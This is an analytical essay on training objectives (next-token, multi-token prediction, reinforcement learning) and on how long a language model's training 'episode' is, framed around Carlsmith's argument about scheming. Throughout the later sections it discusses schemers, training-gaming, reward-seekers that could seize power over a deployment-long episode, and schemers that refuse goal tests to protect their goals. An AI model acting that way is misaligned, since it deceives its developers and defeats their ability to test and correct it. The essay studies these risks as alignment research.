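The path-star task shows that teacher forcing can prevent a model from learning to look ahead, even when the solution is simple. It is weak evidence that this happens often in language, where problems come in many sizes and models can memorize a great deal about the world.

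### Objectives that look further ahead

Several training methods add a loss for tokens beyond the next one. In multi-token prediction, the model has $n$ output parts, or heads, which share most of its layers, and head $k$ predicts the token $k$ places ahead:

$$L=-\sum_t\sum_{k=1}^{n}\ln p_k(x_{t+k}\mid x_1,\dots,x_t)$$

In the path-star task, a head that predicts two places ahead has to find the second node before the input contains the first, so a single lookup is no longer enough. DeepSeek-V3 uses a variant of this multi-token prediction, with an added loss for the token after next, and *AdaMTP* (2026) describes the method as established in large-scale industrial pretraining.

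Gloeckle, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues (2024), in *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction*, found that the benefit of multi-token prediction for programming grew with model size. Their 13-billion-weight model solved more problems than a comparable next-token model, 12 percent more on one programming test and 17 percent more on another. The extra heads made their smallest models worse and did not improve the scores of seven-billion-weight models on multiple-choice tests.

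"Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction" suggests that multi-token prediction gives more weight to tokens that determine what comes next. Suppose one token in a passage is hard to predict and everything after it follows easily. With three prediction heads, the difficulty of that token affects six terms in the loss. Three of them predict the token itself, from three different positions, and three predict later tokens from positions before it. If the token had no influence on later tokens, its difficulty would affect only the first three terms.

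This extra weight still does not reward steering. In the example with "however" and "therefore", a second head would have to predict the word after the choice, which would make it more useful to know how likely each choice is. But the best probability for "however" would remain 0.6, because both heads predict fixed text. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) note in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* that the model still receives the true earlier tokens regardless of what it predicts.

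On graphs with two paths of five nodes, Huang and colleagues reached 100 percent accuracy by adding one head, while next-token training stayed at 50 percent. On a logic task that requires finding values that satisfy a set of conditions, accuracy rose from 10.4 percent to 87.5 percent with seven heads. On an arithmetic puzzle, it rose only from 60.3 percent to 64.9 percent.

They also tested trees that branch at every step, where looking up the previous node does not reveal the next one. On these trees, next-token models did improve with more data, but multi-token prediction still did better in most settings. In a simplified two-layer model, the extra head trains the first layer to attend to the goal, and the second layer then finds the node before it. Next-token training alone mixes the signals for the two layers, which makes this solution harder to find.

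Predicting a few extra tokens can fail when the useful information is further ahead. In *Beyond Multi-Token Prediction*, Mahajan, Goyal and colleagues (2026) found that even a model with four extra heads could not solve graphs with two paths of length eight. In *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025), multi-token prediction with four heads failed on graphs with five paths of length five, while a model trained to rank upcoming tokens by how soon they appear solved the task perfectly.

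Mahajan and colleagues instead train one extra head to predict a summary of the future. In the simplest version, the summary lists which tokens will appear, without their order, and this was enough to solve both of the path-star graphs they tried. In another version, the summary is a hidden state from a second language model that reads the text backwards:

$$L=L_{\text{next}}+\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert A(x_1,\dots,x_t)-r(x_{t+2},\dots,x_T)\rVert^2\big]$$

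Here $A$ is the output of the extra head and $r$ is the hidden state of the backward model. The table gives results for models with eight billion weights. On the programming and mathematics tests, a problem counts as solved if any of 16 attempts is correct.

| Test | Next token only | One extra token | Future summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (science questions) | 71.8% | 73.6% | 76.6% |
| HumanEval+ (programming) | 47.8% | 54.1% | 54.1% |
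| MATH (competition problems) | 34.2% | 30.9% | 35.1% |
| GSM8K (word problems) | 71.6% | 67.8% | 70.5% |

The summary helped on three of these tests but not on GSM8K. Training the backward model roughly doubles the total computation, so the comparison does not show what ordinary training could achieve with the same amount of computation.

*Thinking into the Future* (Noci, Bachmann and colleagues, 2026) describes latent lookahead, a method that gives the model extra steps before it commits to a token. The model feeds its last hidden state back in as if it were the next input, and repeats this several times. Training compares the resulting hidden states with the true upcoming tokens. The states can all attend to one another, so the model can revise its next prediction in light of the later ones. Accuracy rose from 12.5 to 35.5 percent on full-size Sudoku puzzles and from 80.5 to 91.8 percent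 on a test of logical reasoning. Adding the same number of blank tokens for extra computation did not help with Sudoku and raised the reasoning score only to 82.5 percent.

Here the model does receive its own earlier hidden states, and gradients from later losses flow back through them. Training can therefore shape these states, much as if $g_1$ could hide useful decimals for $g_2$. But the target tokens still come from fixed text, so favouring words that lead to easier text does not lower the model's loss.

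### Reinforcement learning on the model's own text

In on-policy reinforcement learning, the model writes the text that it learns from. With weights $\theta$, it writes a response $y$ of $T$ tokens to a prompt $x$ with probability $p_\theta(y\mid x)$. Training tries to raise the expected reward, where $R(y)$ is the reward for the response, also called the return:

$$J(\theta)=\sum_y p_\theta(y\mid x)\,R(y)$$

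The weights now determine how often each response occurs. To find the gradient, one uses the fact that the slope of a probability equals the probability times the slope of its logarithm, $\nabla p=p\,\nabla\ln p$. The logarithm of the response's probability is again a sum over tokens, which gives the policy gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta}\Big[R(y)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta\ln p_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})\Big]$$

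The return multiplies the term for every token in the response. If a 200-token solution earns a reward of 1 for a correct answer at the end, the update raises the probability of all 200 tokens, including the first. Training programs usually subtract an average score, so responses that score below average become less likely. Over many samples, the updates reinforce tokens that make a high score more likely, while the effects of tokens that make no difference roughly cancel out because those tokens appear in good and bad responses alike.

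In the earlier example, suppose the reward is the negative of the later loss, so that "however" earns −5 and "therefore" earns −1. The expected reward is $-5q-(1-q)$, which is highest at $q=0$. Let $s$ be the score that the model converts into $q$, with $q=1/(1+e^{-s})$. The two kinds of training then give these slopes at $q=0.6$:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s}=q-0.6=0\qquad\qquad\frac{\partial J}{\partial s}=-4q(1-q)=-0.96$$

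Next-token training leaves the probability at 0.60. One step of reinforcement learning with a step size of 0.5 lowers it to 0.48, and further steps lower it more.

The same applies to the earlier sentence about prime factors if the model chooses the number. If the reward depends only on whether the factors are correct, reinforcement learning favours numbers that are easy to factor, whereas next-token training favours the numbers that people write in such sentences.

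### Why the trained model may still steer

Training a model on an objective that ignores the consequences of its outputs does not guarantee that the model will ignore them. People choose words for their effects, and a model that predicts people well will reproduce those choices. As janus points out, a model that predicts the words of a power-seeking character will write power-seeking text, even if the model itself does not seek power.

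A model could also acquire aims that extend beyond the next prediction. Two models might both give "however" a probability of 0.6 on the training text, but one has no preference about what comes next, while the other would steer towards text that is easy to predict if it knew its choice would affect what followed. Both have the same loss, so the loss does not favor either one. The difference might appear only when the models generate their own text.

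This argument shows that such a model is possible, not that training is likely to produce it. Janus thinks a model trained only to predict text is relatively likely to end up with aims that match its training objective, but mentions that many researchers expect that predicting goal-directed people requires far-sighted thinking. Janus also knew of no way to verify that a model's internal computation is myopic. The reason to expect steering is more direct for chat assistants that go through reinforcement learning after pretraining, because that stage rewards it.

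## Whether the whole sequence is the episode

Carlsmith's argument about scheming depends on where the training episode ends, but developers do not divide pretraining into episodes. The cross-position gradient makes the whole training sequence an obvious candidate for the episode, but whether it is the right one depends on what counts as an action.

### Two meanings of "episode"

Carlsmith distinguishes two concepts of an episode. One is the incentivized episode, which starts when a model acts and covers the period that training actively punishes the model for not optimizing. Training does not directly pressure the model to consider what its action causes after that period.

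Suppose training runs from January 1 to July 1, 2023. The incentivized episode can then last six months at most, because no gradient can depend on anything an action causes more than six months later. But it may be much shorter. For example, if developers train a model to get as many gold coins as possible within ten minutes, the gradients depend only on what happens in those ten minutes.

The model could still learn the goal of getting as many gold coins as possible over all time, since that goal might earn just as much reward. Carlsmith compares this to evolution, which has run for only a few billion years but produced some people who care about the next trillion years. So the incentivized episode limits what training directly rewards, but a trained model's goals may extend beyond it.

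The intuitive episode is a natural-seeming unit, such as a game of chess or a chat with a user, that developers choose to call an episode and reward at the end. Developers tend to choose units that cannot easily affect one another, so the intuitive episode often matches the incentivized episode, but they cannot assume that the two match.

Carlsmith illustrates this with an agent that chooses each day between taking 1 point of reward for itself and giving 10 points to the next day's agent. If a day is the incentivized episode, training should teach the agent to take the point. When Krueger and colleagues tested simple agents in 2020, basic policy-gradient methods did teach them to take it. Q-learning, which estimates the average reward for each action, sometimes taught the agents to give instead. In one experiment, two of the five agents gave almost 90 percent of the time. Carlsmith's explanation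 is that an agent that usually gives has usually just received 10 points, so its average reward for giving looks high.

Language models are another of his examples. As he understands it, transformers have an incentive to use some of their computation for later tokens. He writes that developers would be misled if they called each next-token prediction an episode and concluded that training never directly pressures the model to think beyond the next token.

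### The case for the whole sequence

Carlsmith does not say how long a language model's incentivized episode is. His remark can be developed into an argument that it is the whole sequence:

1. Pretraining minimizes the sum of the losses in a sequence.
2. The gradient for the computation at one position therefore includes the losses at later positions.
3. Where preparing for later tokens would lower the total loss, training pushes the model to prepare.
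4. The loss in one sequence sends no gradient to the computation in another.
5. The incentivized episode is the period over which training directly pressures the model to optimize.

The episode therefore runs from the current position to the end of the sequence, or to the end of the document if a mask separates documents.

Premises 1, 2 and 4 describe how training programs compute gradients. Premise 3 is also true, but the pressure may be weak. In Wu and colleagues' GPT-2 experiment, removing the cross-position gradient raised the loss by only 0.12 nats per token. The pressure may also fade with distance, so the end of the sequence is an upper limit on where the episode ends, like the six months in Carlsmith's example.

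Premise 5 is less secure, partly because Carlsmith defines the episode by the calendar time over which gradients respond to an action's consequences. In pretraining, the program gives the model the whole text at once, computes all positions in parallel, and updates the model as soon as it has the gradients. A sequence is therefore long only in tokens, which Carlsmith mentions as one possible unit of "model time".

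### What counts as an action

The larger difficulty with premise 5 is that Carlsmith's definition concerns the consequences of a model's actions. In chess, an action is a move. A language model in pretraining both computes hidden states and makes predictions, and the hidden states affect different things than the predictions do.

Let $z_t$ be the scores that the model converts into probabilities $p_t$ at position $t$, and let $e(x)$ be a vector with a 1 for token $x$ and 0 for every other token. The slope of the total loss $L$ with respect to the scores is

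$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_t}=p_t-e(x_{t+1})$$

The slope depends on the prediction and the true next token, but not on any text after that. For a hidden state $h_t$ in a lower layer, the slope is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial h_t}=\sum_{j\ge t}\frac{\partial L_j}{\partial h_t}$$

which includes the loss at every later position that uses $h_t$.

In reinforcement learning, the model samples a token $y_{t+1}$ from its probabilities and continues from there. If the whole response $y$ earns a return of $R(y)$, its contribution to the slope for the scores is

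$$R(y)\,\big(e(y_{t+1})-p_t\big)$$

The expression in brackets is the same as in pretraining, with the sign reversed because training raises reward but lowers loss. But the expression is now multiplied by the return, which can depend on everything the model writes afterwards.

In the earlier example, the model gives "however" a probability of 0.6. If the training text continues with "however", the slope of the loss with respect to that word's score is $0.6-1=-0.4$, no matter how hard the following text is to predict. If the model samples "however" in reinforcement learning and the return is −5, the slope of the reward with respect to the same score is $-5\times0.4=-2$. If the return were −1, the slope would be −0.4.

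There are therefore three possible answers to the question of where the episode ends.

| Action | What its training signal depends on | End of the episode |
|---|---|---|
| Computing a hidden state in pretraining | All later losses that use it | End of the available context |
| Making a prediction in pretraining | The true next token | That prediction |
| Sampling a token in reinforcement learning | The return for the response | End of the trajectory |

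Treating hidden computation as the action fits Carlsmith's remark about how transformers allocate their computation. The experiments with myopic training also support it, since they show that ordinary training can penalize a failure to prepare. But this makes "action" very broad, because a hidden state is an intermediate step in a calculation. The computation in a model's third layer also affects its fortieth layer, and few people would describe the third layer as acting for the future.

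Treating the prediction as the action is closer to the ordinary meaning of "action". It also fits the reason for asking about episodes, which is to find out whether training rewards a model for influencing what happens later. Pretraining doesn't penalize a model for ignoring all the effects of its outputs, because those outputs never enter the training text. However, calling the episode a single token for these reasons could lead someone to make the mistake Carlsmith warns about and infer that the model has no reason to compute anything for later use.

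In reinforcement learning on sampled tokens, the natural episode is the whole trajectory, because earlier tokens change the later text and are credited with its reward. This does not settle how long the episode is in pretraining.

The two answers for pretraining are compatible. Pretraining can reward computation that helps with predictions up to the end of the sequence, but it scores each output only as a single prediction. The longer horizon is relevant to estimating how much a model might prepare internally. The shorter one matters more for scheming, because a schemer chooses its actions for their later consequences. The whole sequence is therefore the episode for the model's computation, but this does not mean that pretraining rewards the model for influencing the rest of the text.

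### Defining the episode by shared reward

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, published in January 2026, instead proposes defining an episode as the set of actions that share reward with the current action. Under this definition, a transcript contains two episodes if the model does a task and then receives a separate reward for reporting its own mistakes, and several transcripts form one episode if developers score the work in them together.

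This works well for reinforcement learning but gives no unique answer for pretraining. Since the token losses add up to the loss on the whole sequence, one can describe the score as a single reward shared by all the predictions or as a separate reward for each. The choice between these descriptions depends on which rewards an action can affect.

The return makes this clearer. In reinforcement learning, the return for an action at time $t$ is often

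$$G_t=r_t+\gamma r_{t+1}+\gamma^2r_{t+2}+\dots$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at time $t$ and $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. At $\gamma=0$, only the immediate reward counts. At $\gamma=0.99$, a reward 100 steps later still counts for about 37 percent of its value.

If $r_t$ is the log-probability that the model gives the true next token in pretraining, the model's current prediction does not affect its later rewards. The best prediction is therefore the same for every value of the discount factor $\gamma$. The discount factor matters only when the model's choices affect its later rewards.

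Even then, a training program can keep the horizon short. In on-policy distillation, a model writes text and a second model scores each token. If the program sets the discount factor to zero, each token gets credit only for its own score. The model still learns from its own text, but it gets no direct reward for choosing a token that improves the scores of later ones.

### Pretraining with a literal reward

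Some newer methods use reinforcement learning on ordinary pretraining text. In *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025), the model writes out reasoning and then predicts the next token in the text. It receives a positive reward if the prediction is correct and zero otherwise.

*RLP* (2025) instead rewards a written thought $c_t$ for how much it improves the prediction of the true token $x_t$:

$$r_t=\ln p(x_t\mid x_{<t},c_t)-\ln\bar p(x_t\mid x_{<t})$$

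Here $x_{<t}$ is the text so far, and $\bar p$ is the probability given by a slowly updated copy of the model that predicts without generating a thought first. If the thought raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.5, the reward is $\ln2.5=0.92$.

In both methods, the sampled tokens are clearly actions, and each episode covers little of the original text. All the tokens in a thought share one reward, which depends on the prediction of the next real token. The model then starts its next prediction from the real text, without the previous thought. A 500-token thought is therefore an episode of 500 sampled tokens used to predict a single token of the text. The hidden states on the preceding text can still receive gradients from the thought, so the horizon for internal computation is different.

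*Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) has the model reason about the next segment of a text instead of the next token. The reward depends on a longer passage, although the documents may be the same. These methods give pretraining a literal reward, but the length of the document does not determine the length of the episode.

### Whether the incentivized episode is well defined

A commenter on the forum LessWrong, responding to Carlsmith's section on episodes, argues that the incentivized episode is not well defined. The commenter says there is no period for which we know by definition that training does not push a model to care about what happens afterwards. We know only that events after training ends cannot influence training.

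The commenter imagines developers who want a model to care about events after some time $t$. They could reward behaviour that suggests such a goal, or use interpretability tools to reward the internal patterns that constitute it. All the rewards would come before $t$, but it would be strange to deny that this training directly pushed the model to care about later events.

The commenter also gives a mathematical analogy. Someone who keeps $x$ small also keeps $x^2$ small, whichever of the two they adjust directly. Similarly, if good performance within the episode reliably goes together with a goal that extends beyond it, training favours that goal. The commenter suggests the term "incentivizing episode", because we know by definition which events produce the incentives but not which goals those incentives favour.

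The commenter mainly objects to a reason Carlsmith gives for not expecting goals beyond the episode: by definition, the gradients "do not directly pressure the model to have them". The commenter calls this false as a general claim, but accepts that the practical consequences may be slight if such pressure turns out to be rare.

Carlsmith had already conceded part of this. He describes two cases in which a longer-term goal could earn more reward within the episode:

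- Wanting gold coins over all time might be a simpler goal than wanting them for ten minutes, which would leave the model more capacity for collecting coins.
- Developers might reward actions that they expect to increase a company's long-term profit, and judge this so well that the best strategy is to pursue long-term profit.

In both cases, Carlsmith accepts that we can say that training pushes the model directly towards the longer-term goal. He still calls the goal "beyond-episode", because the gradients do not causally depend on the later events.

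A footnote extends the second case. Suppose a supervisor predicts how many gold coins an action will yield and updates the model before the coins arrive. If the predictions are perfect, the gradients are the same as if the supervisor had waited. Carlsmith excludes such predictions from his definition and counts only ordinary causal influence. He says a precise definition might be difficult, encourages others to look for one, and calls the incentivized episode a theoretical object that is hard to measure. Nobody replied to the comment on LessWrong.

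The objection to the sentence about gradients is correct, but a narrower form of the concept remains valid. By definition, the gradients do not causally depend on events after the incentivized episode, but whether training favours goals that concern those events is an empirical question.

Pretraining shows why the difference matters. People often write for effects they expect months or years later, as when a lawyer drafts a contract to prevent a dispute. The contract reflects the lawyer's predictions, much as the feedback in Carlsmith's footnote reflects the supervisor's. A model may have to represent these long-term aims to predict the text well, even though all the losses come from a single sequence. It need not adopt the lawyer's aims, but the length of the sequence does not rule that out.

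### Seeking a high log-probability

Carlsmith calls a model "training-gaming" if it understands its training and aims to perform well by the standards of the reward process. A schemer does this to gain power later. A "reward-on-the-episode seeker" does it because it values the reward itself, but only within the current episode.

In pretraining, the reward would be the log-probability the model assigns to the text. Because the text is fixed, distorting one prediction cannot improve a later one. With unlimited computation, a model that maximized its score on the next token would therefore make the same predictions as one that maximized its score on the whole sequence.

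A model with limited computation would use its capacity differently depending on whether it cared about one prediction or the total. In the earlier toy case with two positions, both predictions had to use the same number $h$. A model that cared only about the first prediction would choose $h=1$, while one that cared about the total would choose $h=2$. A model seeking reward on a sequence-long episode would therefore prepare well for later predictions, but ordinary training already favours this preparation even if the model doesn't seek reward.

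In a 2026 post, OpenAI defines reward-seeking as pursuing what the grader rewards rather than what the designers intended. The two are hard to separate in pretraining, because the designers want accurate predictions and the loss measures how accurate the predictions are. A model that valued its score could behave identically to one that only tried to predict the text. They might behave differently if they could tamper with the scoring, but predictions in ordinary pretraining give them no way to do so.

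Once the model writes its own text, there is no true next token to score it against. A model that wanted accurate future predictions might then steer towards text that is easy to predict. According to Redwood Research, it is unclear how a reward-seeker would behave when "reward on the current episode" has no obvious meaning. It might act as though it were still in training. The length of the episode would then depend partly on what the model took its training episode to be.

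What a model regards as the episode could affect how dangerous it is. If it receives its reward after building a single training environment, it has little time to seize power for the sake of that reward. If it regards its whole deployment as one episode, it has many more opportunities. Redwood Research also considers models that care only about the return for the current action. When a response earns a single reward at the end, such a model behaves just like one that seeks reward on the whole episode, so training rewards both equally. Redwood Research finds this narrower aim somewhat less plausible if each action is a single token, because of the limits on computation.

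A model's reasoning may not be enough to tell how far ahead its goals reach. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* discusses the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model near the end of capabilities-focused reinforcement learning. A common reaction was that o3 was "just a reward-on-the-episode seeker" and therefore less worrying. The author thinks "we can't tell what it is".

### Goals that extend beyond the sequence

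Even if the whole sequence is the episode, pretraining gives no direct reward for pursuing anything after the sequence ends. Preparing for another sequence cannot lower the loss in the current one. If this preparation takes up capacity that current predictions need, it raises the loss and training tends to remove it. If it uses only spare capacity, the loss neither favours nor penalizes it. (Selection pressure across many updates to the weights is a separate way in which horizons could lengthen.)

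Longer context windows do not change this argument. Extending a sequence from 4,000 to one million tokens lets later losses train computation much earlier in the sequence, but the sequence still has a last loss. Carlsmith argues similarly that in reinforcement learning, training a model on month-long episodes does not directly pressure it to care about distant galaxies in the year five trillion.

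Carlsmith nevertheless suspects that longer episodes make goals beyond the episode more likely. Training on them may make a model better at reasoning about distant consequences and more used to doing so, which could then help it pursue a long-term goal. He also has an intuition that a model trained to care about what happens over a year is more likely to care about the indefinite future than one trained to care about the next five minutes, but he says he cannot justify it.

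His argument applies only partly to long pretraining sequences. Training on them can teach a model to keep track of information over long distances and to represent the plans of people in the text, but it does not teach the model to choose outputs for their distant effects, which month-long episodes of reinforcement learning would do.

A model could also develop goals that extend beyond the episode because goals do not normally have time limits. In Carlsmith's five-minute math example, the model may simply have learned the goal of getting the problem solved. Adding the time limit to that goal might require further changes to the model that would not improve its performance in training.

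A model may also measure time in units such as clicks or tokens. An assistant could learn that it has 100 clicks to finish a task, which might take a minute in training and several days in deployment. A conversation of 1,000 tokens may take seconds, or several weeks if the user is slow to reply. A goal that always ended within the training episode could then extend far beyond it in calendar time. Carlsmith thinks this uncertainty makes goals beyond the episode more likely.

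The content of the training text is another possible source. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) notes that this text includes a great deal of writing about AI systems, from fiction to technical papers on scheming. Models can apply statements from their training text in new contexts, so if most of the writing about AI systems describes them as misaligned, models may acquire similar tendencies. No gradient would have to pass from one document to another, because each document changes the same weights.

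Gradient descent might also give a model longer-term goals because they lead to training-gaming, which improves the model's performance. Carlsmith is unsure whether this can happen through small changes to the weights, each of which has to improve performance. A slightly longer-term goal may not be long-term enough to make scheming worthwhile. As an analogy, he asks whether a tiny change to the brain of a man who mostly wants to spend time with his family could make him care about the distant future instead. He doubts it, but he does not rule out a similar change in a network with very many weights.

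This route looks especially difficult in ordinary pretraining. A model with the goal of gaining power later would first have to understand its situation, and the goal would then have to help it predict text. But a model with the same abilities and no such goal could predict the text equally well without spending computation on the goal.

In reinforcement learning, developers can test for longer-term goals and train against them. For example, they can offer a model a chance to give up gold coins now for more coins after the episode, and penalize it for accepting. Carlsmith thinks this can work well if they do it before the model understands that it is in training. Once it understands this, a schemer may refuse the offer to protect its goal. Ordinary pretraining cannot include such a test, because the model's predictions have no effect on what it receives later.
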